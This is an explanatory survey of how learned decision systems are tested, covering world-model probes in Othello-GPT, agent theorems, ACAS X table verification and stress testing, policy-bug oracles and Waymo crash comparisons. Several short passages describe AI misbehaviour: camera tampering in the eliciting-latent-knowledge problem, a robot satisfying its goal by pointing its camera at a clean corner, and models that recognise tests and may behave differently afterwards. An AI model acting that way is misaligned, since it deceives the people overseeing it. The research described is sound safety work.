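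In the most important step, the researchers altered the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its calculation. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the stored board helps cause the network's predictions.

A simpler probe, which could only compute a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, had failed in the original experiments, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that it failed because the network stores whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A simple probe for whose disc it is works well. So when a probe fails to find a fact, the network may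 still store it in a different form.

Later work found similar results. A chess network in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) predicts legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a simple probe can read the board position from its activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

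The tests from the taxi study gave more mixed results when Vafa and colleagues applied them to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves. The other, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, did poorly on both and broke down as soon as the researchers forced a move. Random games had produced a better model than expert games, as random routes had in the taxi study.

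In the 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues took several networks that predicted legal moves well and trained them further to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks had recovered enough of the board to find legal moves, but not necessarily the rest. On new tasks that depended on the board, a transformer already trained on Othello was no better than one trained from scratch at giving the same answer for the same board (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84).

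These findings are compatible. The intervention shows that Othello-GPT's choice of legal moves depends on its stored board, but not that the network will use that board for a different task.

### Reading a fact and using it

Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the fact it detects unless a tester also intervenes on the network. Suppose a network stores the brightness of the left half of an image as u and of the right half as v, and turns on the headlights when u + v is low. A probe that calculates u − v can identify without error which side the sun is on. If a tester swaps u and v, the probe's reading reverses but the headlights don't change, because they depend only on the sum.

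Something like this may have happened in the taxi study. A simple probe could read the current junction from the shortest-route network 91% of the time, yet the network's routes collapsed after detours. Either the network did not use that information properly, or it lacked other information it needed, such as which streets lead out of that junction.

Always guessing "empty" would get roughly 47% of squares wrong, but a probe on the untrained Othello network got only roughly 26% wrong. Even random calculations preserve some information about the moves, and the probe can learn to work out part of the board from it. Testers therefore need to compare a probe's accuracy on a trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one.

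To test a driving network, a tester could stage a pedestrian walking behind a van, train a probe to read her position from the network's activations while she is hidden, and then change those activations so that the probe's reading puts her in the car's path. If the car's speed does not change, the network may contain her position without using it to brake.

### What a capable agent must contain

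Two theorems from Google DeepMind give conditions under which an agent cannot do well without a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. The theorem assumes that the agent's chance of success at every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is a form of regret. Under this assumption, anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can work out how the environment behaves.

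The method relies on bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The tester asks a robot to press the button 20 times and to bet that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot succeeds if its bet is right, so a capable robot will choose the more likely outcome. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 5, and "at most k" from 6 upwards, it is acting as if the door opens about six times in 20, or 30% of the time.

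If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, the estimate from such bets is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with true probability P = 0.3, a goal length of n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.10. It falls to about 0.02 when n = 1,001, so agents that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. But for a rare event with P = 0.001 and the original n and δ, the error can be as large as 0.0067, nearly seven times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned whether a pedestrian steps out once or seven times in 1,000 approaches.

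The theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. A car in traffic doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions. For example, its sensors can't detect what is behind a lorry, and it can't undo a crash. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. In a simulated environment with 20 states, they recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the average regret was low.

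*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem, which concerns changes to the environment instead of the goal. An agent whose regret stays low under a large enough set of these changes must have learned approximately what causes what. Suppose a system warns drivers about slippery roads, and umbrellas and wet roads always appeared together in its training data. If a company then hands out free umbrellas on a sunny day, the system will keep giving good warnings only if it has learned that umbrellas don't make roads wet. The theorem covers decisions that don't affect the environment, and it requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable.

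Two papers relax some of the conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent's regret is low on average, and it covers agents that see only part of the state. Such an agent's memory has to separate histories that lead to clearly different outcomes on the tests. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that choose partly at random and don't see the full state.

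The theorems leave much unproven about a system with a narrow job. The shortest-route network had low regret on only one kind of goal, and the theorems don't imply that it has a map that works after a detour. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. A tester also can't run the betting method on an ordinary driving system, because the system accepts destinations but not goals such as "make this pedestrian step out more than three times". Even where the theorems could apply, a tester must first show that the agent has low regret over many varied goals. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

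### What the sensors show and what is true

Cifuentes's result depends on stating goals in terms of the real world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world at all. A cleaning robot with the goal "the camera shows a clean floor" could succeed by pointing the camera at a clean corner.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines a related problem, in which a system does have information that its cameras don't show. In the paper's example, a network predicts future camera images, and a planner picks actions whose predicted images look good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera. The network may have to represent the tampering internally to predict the images correctly, and the problem is how to get the network to report it.

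People can also train the network to answer questions. For the robot, they watch recordings, write down whether the floor was clean, and train the network to give the same answers. The network could learn to do this either by reporting whether the floor is clean according to its own internal model or by predicting what a person watching the recording would say. These two methods give different answers only when the recording misleads people, and in those cases the training answers are wrong. High accuracy on the labelled recordings therefore can't show which method the network has learned.

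Testers can make some progress by putting dirt where they know it is but the camera can't record it, or setting up similar situations, and checking what the network reports. This tests only the deceptions they think of, and it becomes harder as systems predict things that people can't independently check.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tests whether correct answers can be read from a model's internal activations. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the errors and knew every correct answer. A probe trained on cases that people can check might still predict human opinion instead of the truth in cases that they can't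 check.

### Reading internal states in late 2026

A probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. Anthropic has trained its language model Claude to translate the model's internal activity into readable text, which could reveal facts that nobody had listed in advance. Anthropic has also found internal content in Claude that doesn't appear in the model's output, so reading only the output can miss things.

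A translation of this kind also needs checking, because the text comes from a trained network and may be plausible without accurately describing the internal activity, much like the cleaning robot's answers. One way to check it is to change the internal numbers that supposedly correspond to part of the text, such as a statement that the model has registered a locked door. If the text is accurate, this should change both the text and what the model does about the door.

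Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the team now judges its methods by whether they help with measurable tasks connected to safety. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to register that it is being tested. In that work, the simple method of adding a pattern to the model's internal numbers worked better than more complicated methods. Evaluation awareness matters for any test before deployment because a system that can recognise a test may behave differently once the test is over.

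## What does the best available solution mean, and what happens when it can be computed?

A system can perceive its surroundings correctly and still choose a poor action. To measure how poor the action is, a tester has to compare it with the best one available. Which action is best depends on what information the system could have had and how long it had to decide.

### Three meanings of "best"

In the crossing example from the first section, a pedestrian is in the road on 1% of approaches, and the detector finds 95% of pedestrians with a 2% false-alarm rate. The loss is 1 for slowing down and 10,000 for hitting someone. To keep the calculation short, we assume that slowing down always prevents a collision and that driving on always causes one if someone is there.

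- **Best given the true state.** A driver who always knew whether someone was there would slow down on 1% of approaches, for an average loss of 0.01.
- **Best given the sensors.** Suppose the car gets two frames with independent errors. The best rule is to slow down if either frame shows a pedestrian. The car then slows on 4.9% of approaches and hits someone on one in 40,000, for an average loss of 0.30. No software can do better with these two frames.
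- **Best given the time to compute.** Suppose the computer can process only one frame before it has to decide. Even after an empty frame, driving on has an expected loss of 5, so the car has to slow down every time, for an average loss of 1.

Regret is the system's average loss minus the average loss of the best policy under the same conditions. The car that slows down every time has a regret of 0.99 compared with the driver who knows the true state, 0.70 compared with the best use of both frames, and zero compared with the best it could do in the time available. A regret figure therefore means little unless the tester states the comparison. The comparison also helps the tester decide what to change. A better sensor could reduce the gap between average losses of 0.01 and 0.30, and a faster computer could close the gap between 0.30 and 1, but rewriting the policy would reduce neither.

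### Finding the part that causes the regret

In a simulator, a tester can replace each part of a system with a perfect one and measure how much the result improves. In an invented example from a busier street, the tester runs the same approaches six times, replaces one more part each time, and always calculates losses using the correct penalties.

| Software | Average loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
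| As built | 2.0 | |
| With the right objective | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Also searching every possible plan | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Also with the true probabilities of how people move | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Also with the correct belief state | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Also with the true state | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The objective might be wrong because the programmed loss for sharp braking is too high. Compared with the best policy for its sensors, the car has a regret of 1.6, and prediction accounts for the largest part of it. The last 0.3 comes from the sensors, so better software can't remove it. Some of the 0.2 for search may also be impossible to remove if no computer that fits in the car can search every plan in time.

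The split of credit depends on the order in which parts are replaced. Suppose a car loses track of pedestrians and also can't predict that they will cross, and either fault is enough to cause a crash. Repairing only one doesn't prevent the crash, so whichever repair comes second gets all the credit. A tester can try several orders, and a part that matters in only some of them probably interacts with another part.

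### What the sensors allow

Nobody can try every policy on a real robot to find the best one for its sensors. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) calculate an upper limit on how well any policy can perform with given sensors, regardless of its network size or how much computing it uses.

For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the limit depends on two numbers. One is q, the best average reward the robot could get without using its sensor at all. The other is I, the mutual information between the observation and the true state, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the state. The average reward p of any policy has to satisfy

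p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)) ≤ I

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and the gap is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it picks the correct side. Without a sensor it succeeds half the time, so q is 0.5. If its sensor reports the correct side 80% of the time, I is about 0.193, and the largest p that satisfies the formula is 0.8. The robot can reach this limit by going to the side the sensor reports. In other problems the limit may be higher than any policy can achieve.

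The limit depends on the task as well as the sensor. If the gap were always on the left, the robot would need no sensor. In one of the paper's tests, a robot has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Going left, right and right again works from every starting position. With a sensor that gives no information, this fixed sequence earns an average reward of 3.425, and the calculated limit is 3.5.

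In another test, a simulated robot chooses one of ten paths past six randomly placed pillars. With a depth sensor that measures distance along five lines, no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time (a limit that holds with 95% confidence). A neural network using a 50-line sensor avoided collisions about 86% of the time. No amount of training can get a robot with the five-line sensor to 86%, so a developer who needs that rate has to replace the sensor.

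Majumdar and colleagues open with the dispute between Tesla's camera-only approach and Waymo's use of more sensors. They ask whether using only cameras limits how low a car's collision rate can go, but they don't answer the question. Their method needs an accurate model of the sensor's errors, which is hard to get for a camera in glare, and it has to go through every possible sequence of actions. They leave similar limits set by computing power and memory to future work.

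### Working backwards from a collision

For some problems, engineers can compute the best policy as well as a limit on its performance. One example is ACAS X, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, developed to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS, which large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close.

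TCAS uses hand-written rules and assumes that pilots respond in a standard way. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb, but the pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend and collided with an aircraft whose pilot was obeying TCAS. Reversing the advisory to the pilot who was obeying TCAS would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow for that.

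For ACAS X, engineers instead modeled how aircraft and pilots behave, assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, and had a computer work out the best advisory for every situation. The state includes the height difference between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, their horizontal distance, relative speed and direction, and the previous advisory. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty. Issuing an advisory carries a small penalty, and reversing or strengthening one adds a further penalty.

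Here is a much smaller invented version. Two aircraft will pass each other in two steps, and their height difference comes in whole levels. Level 0 at the moment of passing is a collision and costs 1,000. In each step without an advisory, our aircraft stays at its level with a probability of 80% and moves up or down one level with a probability of 10% each. An advisory to climb costs 1. It raises the aircraft one level 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. (Levels below the other aircraft mirror those above, with an advisory to descend.)

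The computation starts at the moment of passing. One step earlier, an aircraft at level 1 without an advisory has a 10% chance of dropping to level 0, so its expected cost is 100. With an advisory to climb, the cost is only 1. The best cost at level 1 is therefore 1, and the computer uses that figure for the step before:

no advisory: 0.1 × 101 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 10.9

climb: 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.1

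where 101, 1 and 0 are the best costs at levels 0, 1 and 2 one step later.

| Level | One step before: no advisory | One step before: climb | Two steps before: no advisory | Two steps before: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 101 | 81 | 12 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

This method is called dynamic programming. The version of ACAS X that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe had up to 10 million states. Computing its table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and storing it took 300 megabytes. There are more possible flight paths than particles in the universe, but the computer doesn't have to list them because each table entry depends only on the entries one step later.

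In flight, the exact state is uncertain, so once a second the system updates its belief state and averages the table's costs, using the belief state's probabilities as weights. Suppose that two steps before passing, it gives level 1 a probability of 30% and level 2 a probability of 70%. The average cost is 0.3 × 10.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 3.34 without an advisory and 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.03 with an advisory to climb. The system should therefore advise climbing, even though the aircraft is probably at level 2, where the best choice is to give no advisory.

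This average is a shortcut because the entries are calculated as if the system will know the exact state from the next step on, so they give an action no credit for what it might reveal. A lost robot using such a table would never look for a landmark to work out where it is. For aircraft, the shortcut probably loses little, because the sensors provide new measurements every second whatever the pilot does.

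### Optimal for which pilots?

Such a table is the best possible for its model and costs, and changing either can change the best action. If an advisory cost 60 instead of 1 in the small example, waiting would be the best choice at level 1 two steps before passing, with an expected cost of 64 against 66 for issuing an advisory. If pilots obeyed only half the time, climbing at level 0 one step before passing would cost 501 instead of 101.

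Kochenderfer and colleagues show a similar effect in a simplified version of ACAS X. Its best policy gives no advisory when less than five seconds remain, even if the aircraft are about to collide. The model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so an advisory that late could only add to the total penalty. Some real pilots respond faster, and the full model assigns probabilities to a wide range of delays. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a system optimised for one fixed pilot response can become less safe when pilots deviate from it.

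The FAA and its partners therefore did not rely on the optimisation alone. They compared ACAS X with TCAS in simulated encounters. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give results for a late version of ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners:

| Simulated encounters | Near collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | With ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
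| 6 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

In a separate set of about 293,000 encounters, ACAS Xa alerted 52% fewer aircraft. It is clearly better than TCAS on these measures, but how much safer it is depends heavily on which encounters are used. RTCA, a US standards body for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

The 2012 version did worse than TCAS in one situation, when aircraft were landing side by side on parallel runways. It gave 10,363 advisories there, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. The engineers had left parallel approaches out of the model because these are dangerous only if someone makes a mistake, so the optimisation did not take into account that aircraft on them normally fly close together. Checking the table would not have revealed the gap, because every entry was correct for the model.

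### Advisories outside the proved region

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, compared the table with a separate mathematical proof. For each advisory they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows the advisory can't have a near collision. They did this in three steps:

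1. They assumed that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the other one keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the pilot obeys with at least a certain acceleration.
2. They derived a formula for each safe region and proved it correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.
3. They checked the advisory at all 648,591,384,375 points in the ACAS X table against the formula.

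For example, suppose two aircraft are level at the same height, 20 seconds from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and one pilot immediately obeys an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Accelerating upward at a quarter of gravity, that pilot's aircraft reaches the advised speed after 3.1 seconds and is about 460 feet higher after 20 seconds. It then keeps climbing, so the advisory is safe. This takes a few lines of arithmetic, whereas simulating every possible flight from every point would never finish.

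With a three-second delay before the pilot responds, either the table's advisory was provably safe or no advisory was at 97.7% of points. At the other 2.3%, or 15 billion points, the table's advisory was not provably safe, but another advisory would have been. Real aircraft rarely reach many of these points, so 2.3% is not the share of encounters that are dangerous.

In one case, an aircraft using ACAS X is climbing while another, 1,200 feet above, descends towards it. The two would have passed through the same altitude well before they came close horizontally. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb, so the aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the other one descends into it. The researchers traced this largely to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve the timing.

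Many of the 15 billion points were less serious, because the proof required the first advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can correct its advisory a second later. A follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), also accepted advisories that a later one could correct. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots were assumed to respond. The check took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

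Some of the remaining counterexamples may be false alarms, because the proved regions are slightly too small. Others may arise because the table penalises every advisory, so it sometimes allows a small risk to avoid giving one. The comparison also covers only the points in the table, whereas in flight the system interpolates between them and doesn't know its position exactly. Later proofs relaxed the assumption about the other aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) notes that earlier analyses had severely restricted how that aircraft could fly, and treats the encounter as a game in which it can manoeuvre.

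### Searching for the most likely near collision

The proof covered straight flight. To look for failures in more complicated encounters, Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, which searches a simulator for the most probable path to a failure. Almost any system fails after enough very unlikely events, and an ordinary search may return a failure of that kind.

The search program chooses what happens in the simulator at each step, such as when a pilot turns or begins to descend, and gets a score:

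- For each step, it gets the logarithm of the probability of what happened.
- If the run ends in a near collision, it gets a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.

The closest distance guides the search towards a near collision, and the logarithms then steer it towards the most likely one. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Ten events with a probability of 50% each score −6.9 in total, while a single event with a probability of one in 10,000 scores −9.2, so the program ranks the ten ordinary events higher.

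The FAA supplied a prototype of ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state the researchers couldn't read, so they let the search control only the simulator's random numbers. The search tried many sequences of these numbers, returned more often to opening parts that had scored well, and replayed them exactly by reusing the same numbers.

The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the program was designed to find it, so these aren't failure rates. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. In one of the 18, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in height, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft.

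The search found a design problem in encounters between three aircraft. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each sends the other a message not to climb or not to descend. In some encounters all three received conflicting messages, and the system gave them all the same vertical speed, so they approached each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it for both TCAS and ACAS X.

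Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for cases where only one failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. Some of the 28 involved late alerts. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before alerting. This avoids many needless advisories but leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. The designers could have made ACAS X alert earlier, but it would then have interrupted pilots more often in ordinary flight.

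The simulated sensors had no errors, and the simulated pilots always obeyed the vertical advisory after a fixed delay. The search therefore couldn't have found a case like Überlingen, where a pilot did the opposite of what the system advised.

### Squeezing the table into a network

ACAS X is now a family of systems. It includes Xa for commercial aircraft, Xu for large unmanned aircraft, sXu for small ones, and Xr for helicopters and air taxis, according to the page *ACAS X* from MGHPCC, a Massachusetts computing centre.

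ACAS Xu can also advise turns, which requires a much larger table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe one with seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in height, and the previous advisory. Even after the engineers removed entries to make it 180 times smaller, the table held 600 million numbers and took up over 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers can handle about 120 megabytes.

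They trained neural networks to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. When the two best advisories have nearly the same score, a small error can make the network choose the wrong one. The training therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. With this penalty, the network gave the same turning advisory as the table in 90% to 94% of cases, compared with 72% to 74% without it. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures, apparently because it smoothed out jumps between the table's points.

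That still leaves many states in which the network and the table disagree, and average results can hide a dangerous disagreement. A set of 45 such networks became a standard test for verification tools. Researchers wrote ten properties for them, such as that a network should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network has only 300 neurons, so current tools can usually determine whether it satisfies a property. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) reports correct results, though an exact analysis of one property timed out on three networks.

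Such properties concern a single advisory, and a series of reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. When *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) appeared, nobody had proved that the networks prevent a collision from every starting position, because the networks were so complex. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to see which starting states could lead to them, and found that some encounters do end in a collision. They found this even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, and another aircraft that flies straight, all of which favour the networks. The result applies to an early prototype, but it came after years in which most research had checked only single advisories.

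Researchers have recently tried to make the compressed version easier to check. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes rounding the inputs to a grid so that a computer can run the network on every possible input. A hybrid design called a Safety Net divides the inputs into boxes and checks in each box whether the network can give an advisory that conflicts with the table. The aircraft keeps the original table for boxes that fail this check. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that in an earlier version for turns, the network took up more memory than the remaining part of the table.

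In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) store the table as a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the inputs instead of using a network. Identical parts of the diagram are stored only once. The diagram gives exactly the same advisories as the table, and a computer can check a property of all the advisories at once. For a problem with only seven variables, this seems better than approximating the table and then trying to prove that the approximation is harmless. It wouldn't work for camera images, because there is no table to start from.

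### Where the costs come from

An exact copy of the table also contains its mistakes, such as the timing error that Jeannin and colleagues found. Showing that a solution is optimal, one of the challenges on Redfield's list, is easy for ACAS X because anyone with the model and the costs can recompute the table and compare.

Defining the optimum took much longer. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe how the development team computed a table, tested it in simulated encounters and had experts review the results. If the experts disliked something, such as too many reversed advisories, the engineers adjusted the system, computed a new table and tested it again. They had completed six rounds by 2012. One aim was to stop alerts when two aircraft fly level with 500 feet between them, which is legal and safe but accounted for about half of all TCAS advisories in the US.

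The engineers tuned the system until its behaviour satisfied the experts, so proving that the table is optimal doesn't independently show that it is good. Independent evidence has to come from measures other than the system's own total cost, such as near collisions compared with TCAS or advisories outside a proved safe region. In the small example, the tables for an advisory cost of 1 and of 60 are each optimal for their own cost. To choose between them, a tester has to decide how many needless advisories are worth one avoided collision and find out how often pilots ignore a system that interrupts them too much.

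## How can a solution be judged when nobody knows the best one?

Engineers could compute a table of the best ACAS X advisory for every situation because a few numbers are enough to describe two aircraft. A car at a busy junction and most robots can be in far too many situations for such a table, so testers need other ways to tell whether a decision was good.

### Searching for a better plan

A car may have a tenth of a second to choose an action, but a tester can let a computer work on the same situation all night. If the computer finds a better plan, the car's choice was not the best. Suppose a delivery van's software plans a route that costs $30 to drive, and a long search finds one that costs $24. The best route costs $24 or less, so the software's regret, the extra cost of its route over the best one, is at least $6. It could be more, because an even cheaper route may exist.

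In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues build a testing method on this idea. They define a bug as a situation from which some other policy would do better. They also prove that a tester who has only upper and lower limits on the best cost can't confirm a bug without a better solution. For example, if a policy's route costs 30 and the tester knows only that no route costs less than 15, the regret is at most 15, but it may be zero because the best route may cost 30.

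One study tested neural networks trained to solve planning puzzles. It took puzzles that a network could solve from the usual start, made random moves to reach new positions, and let the network continue from there. In a puzzle called VisitAll, the network failed to finish from about 80% of the new positions, though all of them were solvable. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the network always finished, but a program that looks for shortcuts in finished plans found a shorter plan 90% of the time.

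A plan may be poor even if a search finds nothing better. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods of finding faults on the same kind of puzzle. In a block-stacking puzzle, one program tried every pair of next moves, let the network finish from there, and found faults in 60% of positions. All the methods together found them in 69%. Nobody knows how many faults remained, because computing the best plans would have taken too long.

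The better plan can also come from an earlier version of the network. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) save versions of a network during training and compare the final one with them. If an older version does better from some position, the final one has a fault there. The method can also switch between versions partway through a plan. It found faults about as well as the best existing methods, and combining it with others worked better still.

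### Judging with hindsight

A recording shows what happened after a decision, and the comparison becomes unfair if a tester gives the search program that information. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor or a long one. The long one always takes 4 minutes. The short one takes 2 minutes, except on one day in 20 when something blocks it and the trip takes 12. The robot can't tell in advance whether the short corridor is blocked, so it should take that one, which averages 2.5 minutes.

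On a day when the short corridor is blocked, a program that knows about the blockage will report that the robot wasted 8 minutes. But always sending the robot the long way would raise the average trip from 2.5 minutes to 4, so trying the short corridor was the right decision even on days when it was blocked. For a fair comparison, the tester should give the program only the information the robot had and average the results over many possible days.

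Perfect foresight still gives an upper limit on regret. With it, the robot would average 2.1 minutes, and no policy can beat that. The robot's regret is therefore at most 0.4 minutes, though here it is zero.

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues address this problem in simulated games. They call a failure a "seed-bug" if another policy could have avoided it under exactly the same random events. They warn that a decision that fails under one set of events may be a good one under others. But seed-bugs are much faster to check, and in a moon-landing game, 98% of those their method reported were also faults when judged across different random events.

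### Making the problem easier

A tester can sometimes find a fault without a better solution for comparison. If a car gets through heavy traffic safely but crashes when the tester removes one of the other cars, its policy is faulty, because it could have driven exactly as it did in the heavier traffic. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, which means checking whether two results relate as they should when nobody knows what either result should be.

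Eniser and colleagues prove that the method works when the policy's failures are partly due to chance. Let s be the harder situation and t the easier one. Write f for the policy's probability of failure and f* for the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the policy does worse in the easier situation, then

f(t) > f(s) ≥ f*(s) ≥ f*(t)

so some other policy would fail less often in t. The tester needs to know only that t is easier.

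They tried this on three trained networks. One steered a car along a two-lane highway, one landed a spacecraft and one controlled a walking robot. To make the tasks easier, they removed a car, lowered the ground to give the spacecraft more time, or smoothed the robot's path. The highway game was simple enough to compute every fault exactly. The test situations contained 589 faults on average, and the method found 553 of them.

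In the moon-landing game, counting crashes would have been a misleading way to judge the policy, because at least half of the failures in the test situations were unavoidable.

Eisenhut and colleagues automate the method and extend it to problems that differ by a known amount. Suppose a van's software finds a route that takes 20 minutes when every road is open. The tester closes one road and knows that a detour around it adds at most 4 minutes. The software could keep its old route and take the detour, which would take at most 24 minutes. If it now plans a route that takes 27, its regret is at least 3 minutes. In a satellite puzzle, comparisons like this found faults in 53% of positions without any search, while all the methods together found them in 58%. In the block-stacking puzzle, the comparisons found none without search.

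A policy can pass these tests and still be bad. For example, a driving policy passes if it crashes in both heavy and light traffic, or if it never moves the car. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned policies, states that satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct.

On a real road, it can also be hard to tell which situation is easier. Removing a slow lorry may let the cars behind it speed up, so the car under test has to deal with faster traffic. This couldn't happen in the highway game, because the other cars kept a constant speed.

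Developers can use the faults they find to improve a policy. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, restarted training runs from situations where the policy had shown faults. Across six simulated tasks, faults fell clearly in two and slightly in two others, with mixed results in the last two. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *On Picking Good Policies*, tested several versions of a network for faults and chose the least faulty. This produced good policies more reliably.

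### Comparison with an attentive driver

Human drivers are an obvious standard for judging an AI driver, but people sometimes drive drunk or look at their phones, so Waymo built a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and acknowledges that no real person is so consistently attentive.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software with this model as follows:

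1. They requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They received records for 92, and an engineering firm reconstructed 91 of these.
2. In simulation, they replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software.
3. They selected the 16 cases in which someone else did something unexpected and Waymo's car had to brake or swerve hard.
4. They reran those cases with the human model taking over at the moment of danger.

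The modelled driver's reaction time depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds up, and Waymo fitted this reaction time to recordings of real drivers. The modelled driver then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared and may also swerve.

| | Waymo's software | Human model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

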